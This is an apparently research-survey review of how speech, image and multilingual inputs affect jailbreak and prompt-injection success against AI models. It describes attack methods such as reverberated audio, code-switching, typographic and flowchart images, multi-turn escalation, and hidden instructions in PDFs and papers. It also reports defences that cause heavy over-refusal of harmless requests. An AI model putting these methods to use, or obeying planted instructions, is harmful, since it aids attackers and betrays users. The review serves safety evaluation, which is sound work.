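| Alteration | Word error rate | Average rise in attack success |
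|---|---|---|
| Echo | 11% | 11.7 points |
| Guitar reverberation | 26% | 27.4 points |
| Room reverberation | 65% | 23.3 points |
| Railway reverberation | 71% | 22.2 points |

(Whispering is missing because its results look corrupted. Nine of its 30 figures match, to two decimal places, a reverberation figure for the same model and language. Four of the 30 figures for guitar reverberation also repeat figures for another kind of reverberation, so its average is approximate.)

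Attack success peaks at the middle error rate and hardly falls after that. If the distortion only hid the dangerous words, success should rise at first and then fall sharply once the rest of the request became unrecognisable. The hardest case to explain is Portuguese speech with room reverberation, where the word error rate was 95% but Llama Guard 3 still labelled about a quarter of the responses unsafe. It is difficult to see how a model could give useful help with a request after recognising almost none of the words correctly.

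However, an average word error rate can overstate or understate how much meaning was lost. Recognisers sometimes produce long stretches of text that nobody spoke when speech is unclear, and since added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. In *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark of distant and noisy speech, the smallest version of Whisper reached 137%. A few recordings like that could push up the Portuguese average while many others remained intelligible. A low rate can also hide a serious change. "Tell me how to open the blue box" has eight words, so hearing "close" for "open" gives an error rate of only 12.5% but reverses the request. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in software that writes medical notes. Steady background noise raised the word error rate by 0.71 points but nearly doubled the rate of unsafe notes.

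Roh and colleagues' manual check of the judge, Llama Guard 3, does not help much either, because it covered only responses to speech with an echo, the mildest alteration in the table, and none to reverberant speech. They read 50 responses per language and found that the judge had wrongly labelled about 1.6% of them unsafe. The reverberation was also unusually severe. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), which pairs clean and reverberant recordings, reverberation raised the same recogniser's word error rate by only 2.31 points.

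Both explanations are probably partly right, so the 27-point rise does not show that 27 more requests in every hundred received real help. The result for clean German speech is more reliable in this respect. Even the whispered German recordings had a word error rate of only 12%, so the models could probably make out the clean ones.

### A test with harmless requests

Testers can separate the two explanations by sending harmless requests through the same process. If a model still answers those, it can understand the speech. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) did this for code-switching. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 matching harmless ones in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, mixed the languages in pairs, and had a synthetic voice read the results. Native speakers checked the translations and the recordings. A judge sorted each response into refusal, unsafe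 help or "deflection", an irrelevant answer that is close to a failure to understand.

| Average over nine models | One language | English and another | Two languages, neither English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Deflection | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Unsafe help | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

The models understood less of the mixed speech, answering 70.9% of harmless requests spoken in a single language but only 55.7% in mixtures without English. Poorer comprehension alone should have made unsafe help less common, but unsafe help became more common. The fall in refusals is well supported, because human annotators and the judge almost never confused a refusal with unsafe help. The 4.5-point rise in unsafe help is less certain. In the mixture the annotators checked, German with Italian, the judge agreed with them on only 77% of responses, and most disagreements were about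 whether a response was unsafe or irrelevant.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also inserted nonsense words around the dangerous terms, leaving every original word in place. At the highest density of nonsense words, the average rate of unsafe help rose from 18.4% to 24.6%. The models rarely gave these words a harmful meaning, which suggests that the extra sounds made the dangerous terms harder to recognise.

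### Accents

In the study by Roh and colleagues, clean speech in the natural accents had an average attack success rate of 2.54%, close to the 2.02% for American English. The synthetic accents averaged 11.42%, ranging from 2.78% for the Chinese voice to 19.33% for the Japanese one. A voice built for Japanese has to approximate English sounds it wasn't trained on, and the paper gives no word error rates for these recordings, so we can't tell whether the models responded to a foreign accent or to poor speech synthesis.

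The highest figure for any accent came from the Kenyan voice with room reverberation, where MERaLiON gave responses labelled unsafe to 61.25% of requests, a rise of 57.25 points. But each natural accent had only one voice, and the Kenyan one was already hard to transcribe with just an echo. Its word error rate was then 26%, compared with 10 to 12% for the other five. A second Kenyan voice might have given a very different result.

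Recordings of real people show a much weaker effect. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) compared native and non-native speakers of English and found a negligible or statistically insignificant difference in five of eight models. The difference was largest in OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2, which seemed to misunderstand non-native speakers more often and so gave more accidentally harmless answers. But the speakers were researchers at European institutions, so the result may not extend to people with stronger accents.

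The effect of accent also depends on the type of distortion. According to *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Whisper made the most errors on Indian-accented English in clean recordings. When silence replaced most of the sound, speakers from England were worst affected, because the recogniser began inserting words they never said. A ranking of accents by error rate in clean recordings may therefore not hold on a bad phone line.

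### What the larger benchmarks found

Several research groups have built public collections of harmful speech since 2025. Early ones such as *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) concentrated on altering the sound. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, applied 20 alterations to thousands of recordings, and Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, compared eight attack methods on 245,355 audio samples. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, put attacks and defences from earlier papers through a common test, while Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, also looked at fairness and privacy. Their results for requests without an added attack are hard to compare directly:

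| Benchmark | Languages | Voices | Models | Result without an added attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | English | Synthetic | 9 | 0.7% to 47.5% unsafe, depending on the model |
| Peng and colleagues | Nine | Synthetic, with a small human set | 12 | 21.5% unsafe in speech, 17.0% in text |
| Feng and colleagues | Mainly English | Synthetic | 10 | 7.1% unsafe |
| Wang and colleagues | English, Chinese | Mostly synthetic | 8 | Refusal about as common in speech as in text |
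| Ceccatelli and colleagues | Five European | Synthetic | 9 | 16.4% unsafe |
| Savoldi and colleagues | Five European | Human | 8 | 5.1% unsafe in English, 10.0% in the others |

The choice of models accounts for much of the spread in results. In the test by Ceccatelli and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help for 2.7% of single-language requests, while the open model Voxtral did so for 46.8%. An average over nine such models therefore depends mostly on which models the researchers picked.

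The benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether speech is less safe than text. Wang and colleagues found little difference for plain harmful requests, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more of them in speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%). Savoldi and colleagues found that speech was the most vulnerable form of input, but their participants read a harmful statement aloud and typed a short follow-up question, so the spoken and written requests differed in more than sound. In a second comparison, the researchers kept the typed request identical and added only a recording of silence or background noise. This increased unsafe or borderline answers in most of the open models, by up to 20 points in Voxtral.

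Altering the sound in a single way has no consistent effect on attack success. Cheng and colleagues found that crowd noise raised it by 16.1 points on the smaller version of SALMONN, an open model, lowered it by 7.7 points on Qwen2-Audio and changed it by less than a point on GPT-4o-Audio. An attacker can instead try many versions of a request. Feng and colleagues varied the accent, emotion, age, speed and language of the voice and counted an attack as successful if any version worked. Attack success rose from 7.1% to 45.8%. The rise could come from the extra attempts rather than the manner of speaking, since about eight independent attempts at 7.1% each would reach the same figure. Real repeats would gain less because some requests are much harder than others. A control that resent the plain recording equally often would show how much the voices contributed.

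*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) has better evidence that delivery matters, because its comparison recordings used the same words. On GPT-4o, emotional or commanding delivery succeeded in 15 of 95 attempts (16%), compared with about 2% for the comparison recordings. A small check with three human speakers also produced unsafe answers. Playing the recordings aloud worked less well than sending the digital files, so tests that upload files may overstate the danger to devices that use a microphone.

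Sometimes the speaker's voice changes what a safe answer is. Wang and colleagues used a child's voice to ask questions that are safe to answer for an adult, such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered all of them as usual, and Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child in only 39.5%. When told in writing that the speaker was a child, the best text model was suitably cautious 92.5% of the time. A benchmark made only of harmful sentences would miss this failure.

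Defences that rely on extra instructions can also make models refuse many harmless requests. In the test by Feng and colleagues, a cautionary prompt cut average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. When Ceccatelli and colleagues told GPT-4o to check its understanding before answering, it refused 89% of the harmless requests.

### The newest commercial voice models

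Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models. Three of them, GPT-realtime-2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, each gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time. GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight, but 9.9% of its answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. The gap between English and other languages came mainly from the open models.

Developers report low failure rates too. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a 100% refusal rate on the 520 AdvBench requests, spoken in a synthetic voice. In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the new model passed 92% of safety conversations and GPT-realtime-2 passed 96%. Direct AdvBench requests in a clear voice are now so easy that they don't distinguish the best models from one another. Tests that combine languages, alter the delivery or continue over several turns are more useful.

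### What synthetic voices leave out

Synthetic speech lets a tester change one thing at a time. A program can read the same sentence in a child's voice and an adult's with identical timing and background, which two human speakers could not do exactly. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) used one American voice for all 1,400 unsafe prompts so that differences between speakers could not affect the results. Synthetic voices can also be good substitutes for human ones for some purposes. When Wang and colleagues repeated four of their tests with human recordings of the same scripts, average scores changed by only about three percentage points.

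A synthetic voice reads out a finished, standard text. People who speak a dialect often use different words and grammar as well as different sounds, and they hesitate, restart sentences and mix languages without planning to. Giving a standard sentence a regional accent tests only pronunciation, and only one version of it, although speakers from the same town differ by age, education and health. For many low-resource languages, testers may not find a usable synthetic voice. The main results above come almost entirely from English, Chinese and large European languages, so they provide very little evidence about spoken Hausa or Quechua.

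Quality checks can narrow the sample further. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic recordings with a word error rate above 5% to make sure the models could understand the speech. The filter removed 9.2% of the African English recordings and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, but no more than 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. It was therefore most likely to exclude recordings in the accents that recognisers handle worst.

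Human recordings avoid some of these problems but are hard to collect. Of the 52 researchers who contributed to the collection by Savoldi and colleagues, only half agreed to have their voices released publicly. In a survey afterwards, 61.5% were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves reading harmful content. Many worried that someone would recognise their voice and associate them with the words, a risk that people who write test prompts do not face.

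## Experiments that combine languages and input types

A model may refuse a request written in Slovenian text or as English words in an image, but comply when the same request is written as Slovenian words in an image. Tests that change only the language or only the input type would miss this. Several research groups have therefore varied both in one experiment, mostly using images. They disagree about whether an image makes a harmful request more likely to succeed.

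### Typographic images

In many of these experiments, the tester sends a typographic image, usually plain black words on a white background, either alone or with a harmless typed message.

A harmful request drawn as words in an image might get past a model's safety training because most of that training consists of refusing typed requests. Drawn words reach the language model through the vision encoder, and the model may understand them well enough to answer without connecting them to the requests it learned to refuse. A filter that checks only typed text will also miss them.

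A typographic image can make a model less likely to refuse a request, which raises the attack success rate. It can also lower the rate by making the model less likely to understand the request, because text in an image is harder for a model to read than typed text, especially in a script that was rare in the vision encoder's training data.

### Testing every combination

In a factorial design, the tester sends each prompt in every combination of language and input type. Here are some invented attack success rates for one model:

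| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 8% |
| Hausa | 7% | 35% |

A test in English alone would show that images add 4 points, and a test with text alone would show that Hausa adds 3. If the two effects simply added up, Hausa images would succeed 11% of the time. The actual figure is 24 points higher, and this excess is called the interaction:

interaction = (Hausa image − Hausa text) − (English image − English text) = 28 − 4 = 24 points

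A negative interaction would mean that images help an attacker less in Hausa than in English, perhaps because the model can't read Hausa in an image. All four cells use the same prompts, so the result can't come from one cell having easier prompts.

### Plain words in an image

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, used this design with seven languages, four forms of delivery and three models. They took prompts from AttaQ, a public collection covering seven kinds of harm, and machine-translated them into six other languages, including Slovenian and Valencian (the variety of Catalan spoken around Valencia). Each prompt went to the models as plain text and as a typographic image with no typed message, and again in both forms with a standard jailbreak instruction in front. They ran the whole experiment on three samples of 140 prompts, for a total of 35,280 conversations, and GPT-4o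 judged the responses.

Without the jailbreak instruction, the attack success rates for text and image were:

| Text → image | English | Spanish | French | German | Czech | Slovenian | Valencian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% → 5% | 1% → 10% | 1% → 13% | 2% → 19% | 1% → 15% | 2% → 21% | 1% → 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% → 4% | 2% → 4% | 4% → 8% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 19% | 5% → 22% | 3% → 6% |
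| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2% → 3% | 1% → 2% | 1% → 4% | 4% → 7% | 2% → 22% | 9% → 29% | 5% → 16% |

In English, images hardly mattered and even made Llama 4 Scout safer. With text alone, GPT-4.1 mini was about equally safe in all seven languages. Testing only in English or only with text would therefore not have predicted the 32% attack success rate for Valencian images, where the interaction is 27 points. Images lowered the refusal rate for Valencian from 83% to 51%, almost exactly as much as they raised attack success. This suggests that the images turned refusals into harmful answers rather than merely confusing the model.

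Derner and Batistič found the largest effects in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian, which have less training data than the other languages. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the results, because images raised attack success more in German than in Czech on GPT-4.1 mini and made little difference in Valencian on Llama 4 Scout. Bad translation is also unlikely to explain the gap between text and image, because both used the same translated sentence.

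Adding the jailbreak instruction to an image often made the attack less effective. On GPT-4.1 mini, it cut attack success from 32% to 21% in Valencian and from 19% to 12% in German, possibly because the instruction itself triggered refusals. On Llama 4 Scout, it made images more effective in six of the seven languages. Combining two methods that work separately therefore doesn't always make an attack more effective.

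### When the model cannot read the image

All seven of those languages use the Latin alphabet. Malik and colleagues covered a wider range of scripts by translating MM-SafetyBench, a collection of 1,680 harmful questions, into 11 languages besides English. They sent each question both as typed text with a plain black image and as a typographic image with a harmless typed message. Of the three models they tested, PALO and PARROT learned to handle images in other languages late in training, largely from translated examples. Qwen3-VL learned from material in many languages at several stages of training.

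When the words in the image were English, PALO gave unsafe answers to up to 35% of the questions and PARROT to up to 39%. When they were Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, PALO's rate was between 0% and 4%, some of the lowest results in the experiment. PALO hardly ever refused these questions either. It described scenes that were not in the image or repeated meaningless phrases, so its low attack success rate is not evidence that it was safer in these languages.

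This is the same safety-by-failure pattern that PALO showed with typed requests in Urdu and Bengali, where it gave few unsafe answers but also few refusals. PARROT showed it with typed requests in Turkish, where only 11% of its answers were unsafe. In languages the two models handled well, such as English and Spanish, they gave unsafe answers to 24 to 33% of typed requests.

This kind of safety can disappear without any change to the model. When Malik and colleagues typed the harmless message in English and left the words in the image in another language, attack success rose in several languages. The models could evidently read some of the foreign words, and part of the earlier failure must have come from the typed message. An attacker who speaks both languages could simply choose the more effective mixture. (Adversarial perturbations don't depend on reading, and those that the researchers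 computed in one language also worked in others.)

Qwen3-VL showed the reverse pattern for typed requests, giving unsafe answers least often in English (3%) and most often in Hindi (13%) and Bengali (16%). With typographic images, it gave unsafe answers 5 to 16% of the time and refused 4 to 21% of the time, depending on the languages of the message and the image. Malik and colleagues conclude that its safety is genuine in all 12 languages, and the refusals show that it recognised some harmful requests in each. But at least 63% of its responses to typographic images were neither unsafe nor refusals, since the highest rates of each add up to 37%. Some of these responses may have been sensible, cautious answers and others comprehension failures. The safety labels don't distinguish between the two because the judge had instructions to label gibberish as safe.

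Flowcharts provide a clearer test of reading. Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *MLingualFC*, started from English flowcharts of requests from AdvBench, which break each request into steps and draw them as boxes joined by arrows. They translated the charts into five languages by machine and asked three small open models to complete the steps. A flowchart changes how a request is organised as well as its input type, so the researchers also sent the same steps as typed text. With about 50 requests per language, attack success for the typed steps and for a flowchart drawn in a single row was:

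| Typed steps → flowchart | English | Spanish | Romanian | German | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 30% → 84% | 32% → 81% | 44% → 62% | 34% → 77% | 64% → 19% | 66% → 4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2% → 26% | 4% → 53% | 6% → 64% | 2% → 70% | 8% → 74% | 14% → 6% |
| Pangea 7B | 20% → 54% | 18% → 60% | 40% → 40% | 36% → 49% | 32% → 0% | 52% → 0% |

Flowcharts made the attack stronger in nearly every table cell for Latin-script languages and weaker in every cell for Punjabi. The Hindi results varied by model. Gemma gave harmful answers to 74% of the Hindi flowcharts, the highest figure in its row of the table, while Pangea gave none. Makwana and colleagues attribute the low rates to poor reading of the flowcharts, and their examples support this. Qwen2.5-VL refused a harmful request in typed Hindi but misread the flowchart version as an exam revision plan. When the same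 steps were arranged in a winding layout, it gave advice on working with bamboo.

Layout alone could change the results as much as language did. Stacking a flowchart's boxes vertically raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate of harmful responses in Hindi from 19% to 53% and lowered Gemma's in German from 70% to 34%. The Hindi increase is doubtful because only an LLM judge measured it, and the one response to a vertical Hindi flowchart that the researchers printed was off topic. Native speakers rated responses from Gemma and Pangea. They agreed closely with the judge on Hindi, but they rated 2% of Gemma's responses to vertical Punjabi flowcharts as harmful, while the judge rated 15% that way.

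### Pictures related to the request

Ordinary users are more likely to send a photograph and ask about it than to send an image of their own words. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 pairs, each made up of an image and a question about it, in ten languages. In about half the pairs, the harm is mainly in the typed question and the image is harmless. For example, one pair combines a picture of a tidy office desk with a question about using its file layout to create fake documents. In the other half, the harm is in the image and the question sounds harmless.

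The researchers tested 11 open models that people can run themselves, then three stronger ones, including Gemini 3. GPT-5 judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers about 93% of the time. Average attack success was:

| | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 11 open models, harm mainly in the image | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| 11 open models, harm mainly in the text | 44.1% | 47.9% |
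| 3 stronger models, harm mainly in the image | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| 3 stronger models, harm mainly in the text | 17.6% | 29.8% |

Models are less safe in English and Chinese than in other languages when the harmful content is in an image, but safer when it is typed. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a harmful image before it can give a harmful answer, and that models do this best in English and Chinese. Typed harmful content is easier to understand but harder to refuse, and models also refuse best in English and Chinese. For typed content, the gap between the two language groups is much larger in the stronger models. Gemini 3 gave unsafe answers to 14.7% of questions with harmful text in English and Chinese and 28.1% in the other languages.

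We can't draw conclusions about low-resource languages from these figures. Shi and colleagues count only English and Chinese as high-resource, so their other group includes French, German, Spanish and Japanese, and the benchmark has no language as low-resource as Hausa. The open models' higher rates for typed harm also don't show that text is more dangerous than images, because the two halves contain different requests.

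A smaller experiment does isolate the effect of the image. The researchers took the questions with typed harm and sent them to three open models with no image, with an image of random noise and with the original picture:

| | No image | Random noise | Related picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 19.1% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Eight other languages | 28.2% | 36.3% | 47.9% |

Random noise contains no information about the request, yet it raised attack success by 8 to 15 points. Savoldi and colleagues saw something similar in their speech tests, where adding a recording of silence or background noise made most of the open models less safe, though noise made Llama 3.2 slightly safer in the eight other languages. The figures without an image may also be too low, because the questions refer to a picture and some would have made little sense without one.

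Shi and colleagues tested requests whose harmful content was in the image, using a picture alone, a typographic image or a combination of the two. Average attack success in the 11 open models was 21.2% for pictures alone, 35.5% for typographic images and 40.1% for the combination. Written words probably make the harmful meaning easier for a model to work out.

Newer models were safer overall, but the improvement was uneven across languages. Across three generations of small Qwen models, average attack success fell from 53.8% to 46.5% and then 31.3%, but the gap between the two language groups when the harmful content was typed grew from 2.5 percentage points to 7.0 and then 11.9. A developer that tested only in English and Chinese would have overestimated the improvement for speakers of other languages.

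### The same scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish

The studies so far relied mainly on LLM judges. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used only human judges in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. They took 363 scenarios that 26 experienced testers had written in English for an earlier study. Most used a recognisable jailbreak strategy, such as role-play (127 scenarios) or persuasion (62). Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same strategy. Two native speakers translated everything into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations.

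Four commercial models answered all the prompts between October 2025 and January 2026. Nine native speakers rated each response in their own language on a five-point scale of harm, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 52,272 ratings. Any rating above the lowest point, "not at all harmful", counted as a success, so an answer that one person considered mildly harmful added to the attack success rate:

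| | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Average | 28.8% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 22.0% |

(The paper prints 22.6% for the last average, but the four rates above it average 22.0%.)

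Attacks succeeded less often overall in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (27.8%), and images made little difference in either language. Pixtral Large was the least safe model in English, with an attack success rate of 50.5% across both input types, but in Spanish its rate fell to 32.0% while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%. A company choosing between these two models for Mexican customers would pick the less safe one if it relied on the English results.

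The two languages had separate panels of raters, so some of the difference may come from them. A Mexican panel that was more lenient overall would have made all four models look safer in Spanish, but Qwen Omni did not. The panels could still have disagreed about particular kinds of answer, and the success measure is sensitive to such disagreement because it treats mild and severe harm alike. The reversal also appears in an analysis of the full five-point ratings, which makes it more credible. Having some bilingual people rate responses in both languages would have directly tested whether the panels judged differently.

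Ford and colleagues also conclude that role-play became weaker in Spanish while visually explicit attacks, which pair a harmful image with an innocent caption, became stronger. Their evidence is a comparison of odds (successes divided by failures). In English, the odds of success for role-play were 3.2 times those for prompts padded with noise or distractions, but in Spanish they were only 1.5 times. Dividing 1.5 by 3.2 gives roughly the 0.45 that the researchers report. Role-play probably also became weaker in absolute terms, since it was the most common strategy and overall success fell.

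The result for harmful images is less clear because they were compared with text embedded in an image. Their odds of success were 1.4 times those of embedded text in English and 2.2 times in Spanish, a 1.58-fold relative increase. This could mean that harmful images worked more often in Spanish or that embedded text worked less often, so the study does not establish that harmful images became more dangerous. For example, if embedded text had succeeded 25% of the time in English and 15% in Spanish, the same odds ratios would mean that the success rate of harmful images fell from about 31% in English to 28% in Spanish.

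Ford and colleagues suggest this pattern arose because models learned to recognise the wording of jailbreaks mainly from English examples. But that should make role-play tricks work better in Spanish, and the study found the opposite. A simpler explanation is that the role-play prompts, which the testers wrote in English, lost some of their persuasive force in translation, as can happen even when a translation is accurate. The researchers object that a cultural mismatch would have weakened every kind of attack equally. However, it should have weakened harmful pictures least, because nobody had to translate them.

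Success depended heavily on the individual scenario. According to the statistical model, a scenario one standard deviation above average had nearly six times the odds of success of an average one, so a different selection of scenarios could easily have changed the rates. The authors work for Appen, a data company, and recommend testing by native speakers in each language, the kind of service such companies sell.

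### Altered inputs and changes between turns

Two other studies covered several input types but only English. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 1,900 adversarial prompts, presented as typographic images, as images that broke up or hid the key words, and as synthetic speech with simple changes to the sound.

The results depended heavily on the subject. For general harmful requests, typographic images succeeded up to 9.1% of the time on Meta's Llama 4 models, and images with broken-up words up to 40.8%. For questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, the figures were 75% and 89%. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were much safer, with peaks of 17 to 24% on the same questions. Speech results also varied by subject. On these technical questions, unaltered speech succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o-Audio and speech with an echo 74%, but for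 general harmful requests most alterations succeeded less than 10% of the time. An average over all subjects would therefore depend mainly on the share of technical questions in the test. Kumar and colleagues all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, asked whether an attacker gains anything by changing the input type during a conversation. (This is a different group from the one that made VoxSafeBench.) They first sent 200 harmful requests directly to six models in every input type that each model accepted. The refusal rates were:

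| | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | not accepted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% |

GPT-4o was the only model that refused images much less often than text. None of its answers to the images gave full help, so the drop in refusals did not bring a matching rise in harm. Unusable responses could lower the refusal rate because they did not count as refusals.

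Wang and colleagues then had another model conduct attacks of up to ten turns. One strategy began with harmless questions and escalated, and the other applied pressure from the start. They tested each strategy with text messages only and with messages that rotated between the input types the target accepted. With the escalating strategy, the target gave full help in 28.5% of text-only conversations and 24.0% of rotating ones. With the immediate-pressure strategy, the rates were 27.5% and 24.1%. None of 24 separate comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain from rotation, and after correction for multiple comparisons the only significant effect was a loss of 11.9 points on GPT-4o.

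When the researchers included failed conversations, they found no sign that rotation made the escalating strategy work faster. Among successful conversations alone, the strategy needed fewer turns with rotation on all six models, but there were also slightly fewer successes with rotation. The choice of attacking model mattered far more. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised the escalating strategy's success rate from 25% to 69% on a subset of 50 requests.

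### Do images make attacks stronger?

Images sometimes increase attack success, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from what the researchers compared. Derner and Batistič began with plain requests that the models nearly always refused or answered safely, so adding an image could increase attack success substantially. In the scenarios of Ford and colleagues, the text version already contained a jailbreak strategy, and the image version kept that strategy and added little to it.

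The content of the image also matters. A typographic image repeats the words of a request, while a flowchart also presents the request as a set of steps to complete. Makwana and colleagues controlled for this by typing out the same steps, and the flowcharts were still far more effective in most European languages. A related photograph gives the model context, and even random noise can weaken refusals. A single average for "images" would hide the differences between these attacks.

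For plain requests in English, typographic images seem to be a weak attack on recent commercial models. GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 5% of them, and the newer models from Anthropic and Google that Wang and colleagues tested refused them slightly more often than text requests. However, half of the 200 requests came from AdvBench, which developers have known since 2023. Results from Kumar and colleagues suggest that technical subjects and altered images are harder to handle, at least for Llama 4.

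Outside English, the effect depends on how well a model reads the language in an image and how well it has learned to refuse requests in that form. PALO looked safe when tested with Urdu images because it could not read Urdu. Gemma 4 could read Hindi, and flowcharts raised the success rate of attacks on it from 8% to 74%. The danger is probably greatest when a model's reading has improved faster than its safety training. This would explain why Derner and Batistič found the largest increases in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian, which use a familiar alphabet but have less training data than English. It also means a model's low attack success rates for images in Punjabi or Urdu could rise sharply once a new version learns to read those languages.

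## Experiments with instructions hidden in documents and web pages

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker was the user. A document or web page usually comes from someone else, who can put instructions for the model in it, which is called prompt injection. The user may be unable to see these instructions, because a file can contain text that isn't displayed.

### What a reader sees and what a model receives

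A PDF can hold a text layer (the characters people can search and copy), commands that determine how the page looks, metadata such as the title and author, and embedded images. These parts don't have to match. Office files also keep text in speaker notes, hidden rows and image descriptions, and a spreadsheet stores its numbers separately from the rules for displaying them.

A model may receive the file's extracted text, a picture of each page or both. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, estimates that extraction is about a hundred times cheaper for Office files, and most applications use it. The two routes are exposed to different attacks:

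| Class of attack | Text extraction | Page read as an image |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from human readers | Exposed | Largely protected |
| Visible content that the software drops or reorders | Exposed | Largely protected |
| Instruction printed visibly on the page | Exposed | Exposed if the model can read it |
| Instruction inside an embedded picture | Protected, unless the software also transcribes pictures | Exposed if the model can read it |
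| Adversarial perturbation | Protected | Exposed |

A model that receives both the text and the image of a document, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do with PDFs, is exposed to every attack in the table, but it may also detect when the two disagree.

The page that a program displays from a PDF often differs from the text it extracts. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) tested ten programs on 25 kinds of mismatch between the two, and none was consistent on all of them. Adobe Acrobat did best, but its displayed page and extracted text still differed on nine. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two common extraction tools, included every hidden instruction in the text they extracted.

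Li tested ten tools that extract text from Office files and found 31 places in a file where at least one tool's output differed from what a reader sees. In 19 places a tool passed on text that the reader doesn't see, and in 12 it dropped text that the reader does see. A filter can't simply reject files with hidden content, because many ordinary files contain it. In a sample of 2,229 real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes.

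### How a test is scored

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's report, and somebody has planted an instruction in it to recommend the blue box. The tester records whether the model obeyed the instruction, whether it did what the user asked and whether it told the user about the instruction:

| Response | Obeys the instruction | Does the user's task | Reports the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
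| A good summary that recommends the blue box | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only a recommendation of the blue box | Yes | No | No |
| A good summary | No | Yes | No |
| A good summary with a warning about hidden text | No | Yes | Yes |
| A message that the file is unreadable | No | No | No |

A good summary that also recommends the blue box is the most dangerous response, because nothing about it looks wrong. This combination of a completed task and a successful attack is common. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, attacked an agent that reads web pages and can use tools. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in its test environment, the agent also completed the user's task, so a tester who checked only the task would have missed them.

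A good summary that doesn't warn about the hidden instruction is hard to interpret, because the model may have recognised the instruction and ignored it, failed to understand its language, or never received it. The last is a real problem with long files. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI systems that review research papers, hid text in each paper's conclusion. One of the systems usually cut papers off before that point, so the researchers had to add the text directly to that system's input.

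*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* (2026) ran three tests on the same documents to separate reading an instruction from obeying it. One had the model copy out the planted passage, another had it state what the passage instructed, and the third gave it its normal task and checked whether it obeyed the passage. A Qwen model that read pages as images obeyed on most images when the instruction was to replace the answer. When the instruction was to add something to the answer or change its formatting, the model obeyed in at most 3.7% of the cases where it had copied the passage correctly.

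The copying test can also mislead, because a model that obeys an instruction instead of copying it out appears unable to read it. This happened in 89 of 90 attempts when the documents were supplied as text and the instruction was to replace the answer.

Testers also need a baseline, since a model may do what the attacker wants without any attack. In the paper-review task of *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, one model met the attacker's goal 3% of the time with no planted instruction and 100% of the time under each of six simple attacks. The baseline makes little difference there, but it matters a great deal for adversarial perturbations. *VisInject* (2026) applied these to seven images, including a scanned bill, and showed the altered images to four models. By an automatic measure, the perturbations disrupted about two-thirds of the answers. But the attacker's intended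 content appeared in only 1.4% of answers about the bill, the highest rate for any of the seven images. Counting every changed answer as a successful injection would have greatly overstated the attack's success.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-known real case concerns peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025) reports that most were computer science papers and none had yet gone through formal review. Their authors had used white or tiny type to hide requests for positive comments.

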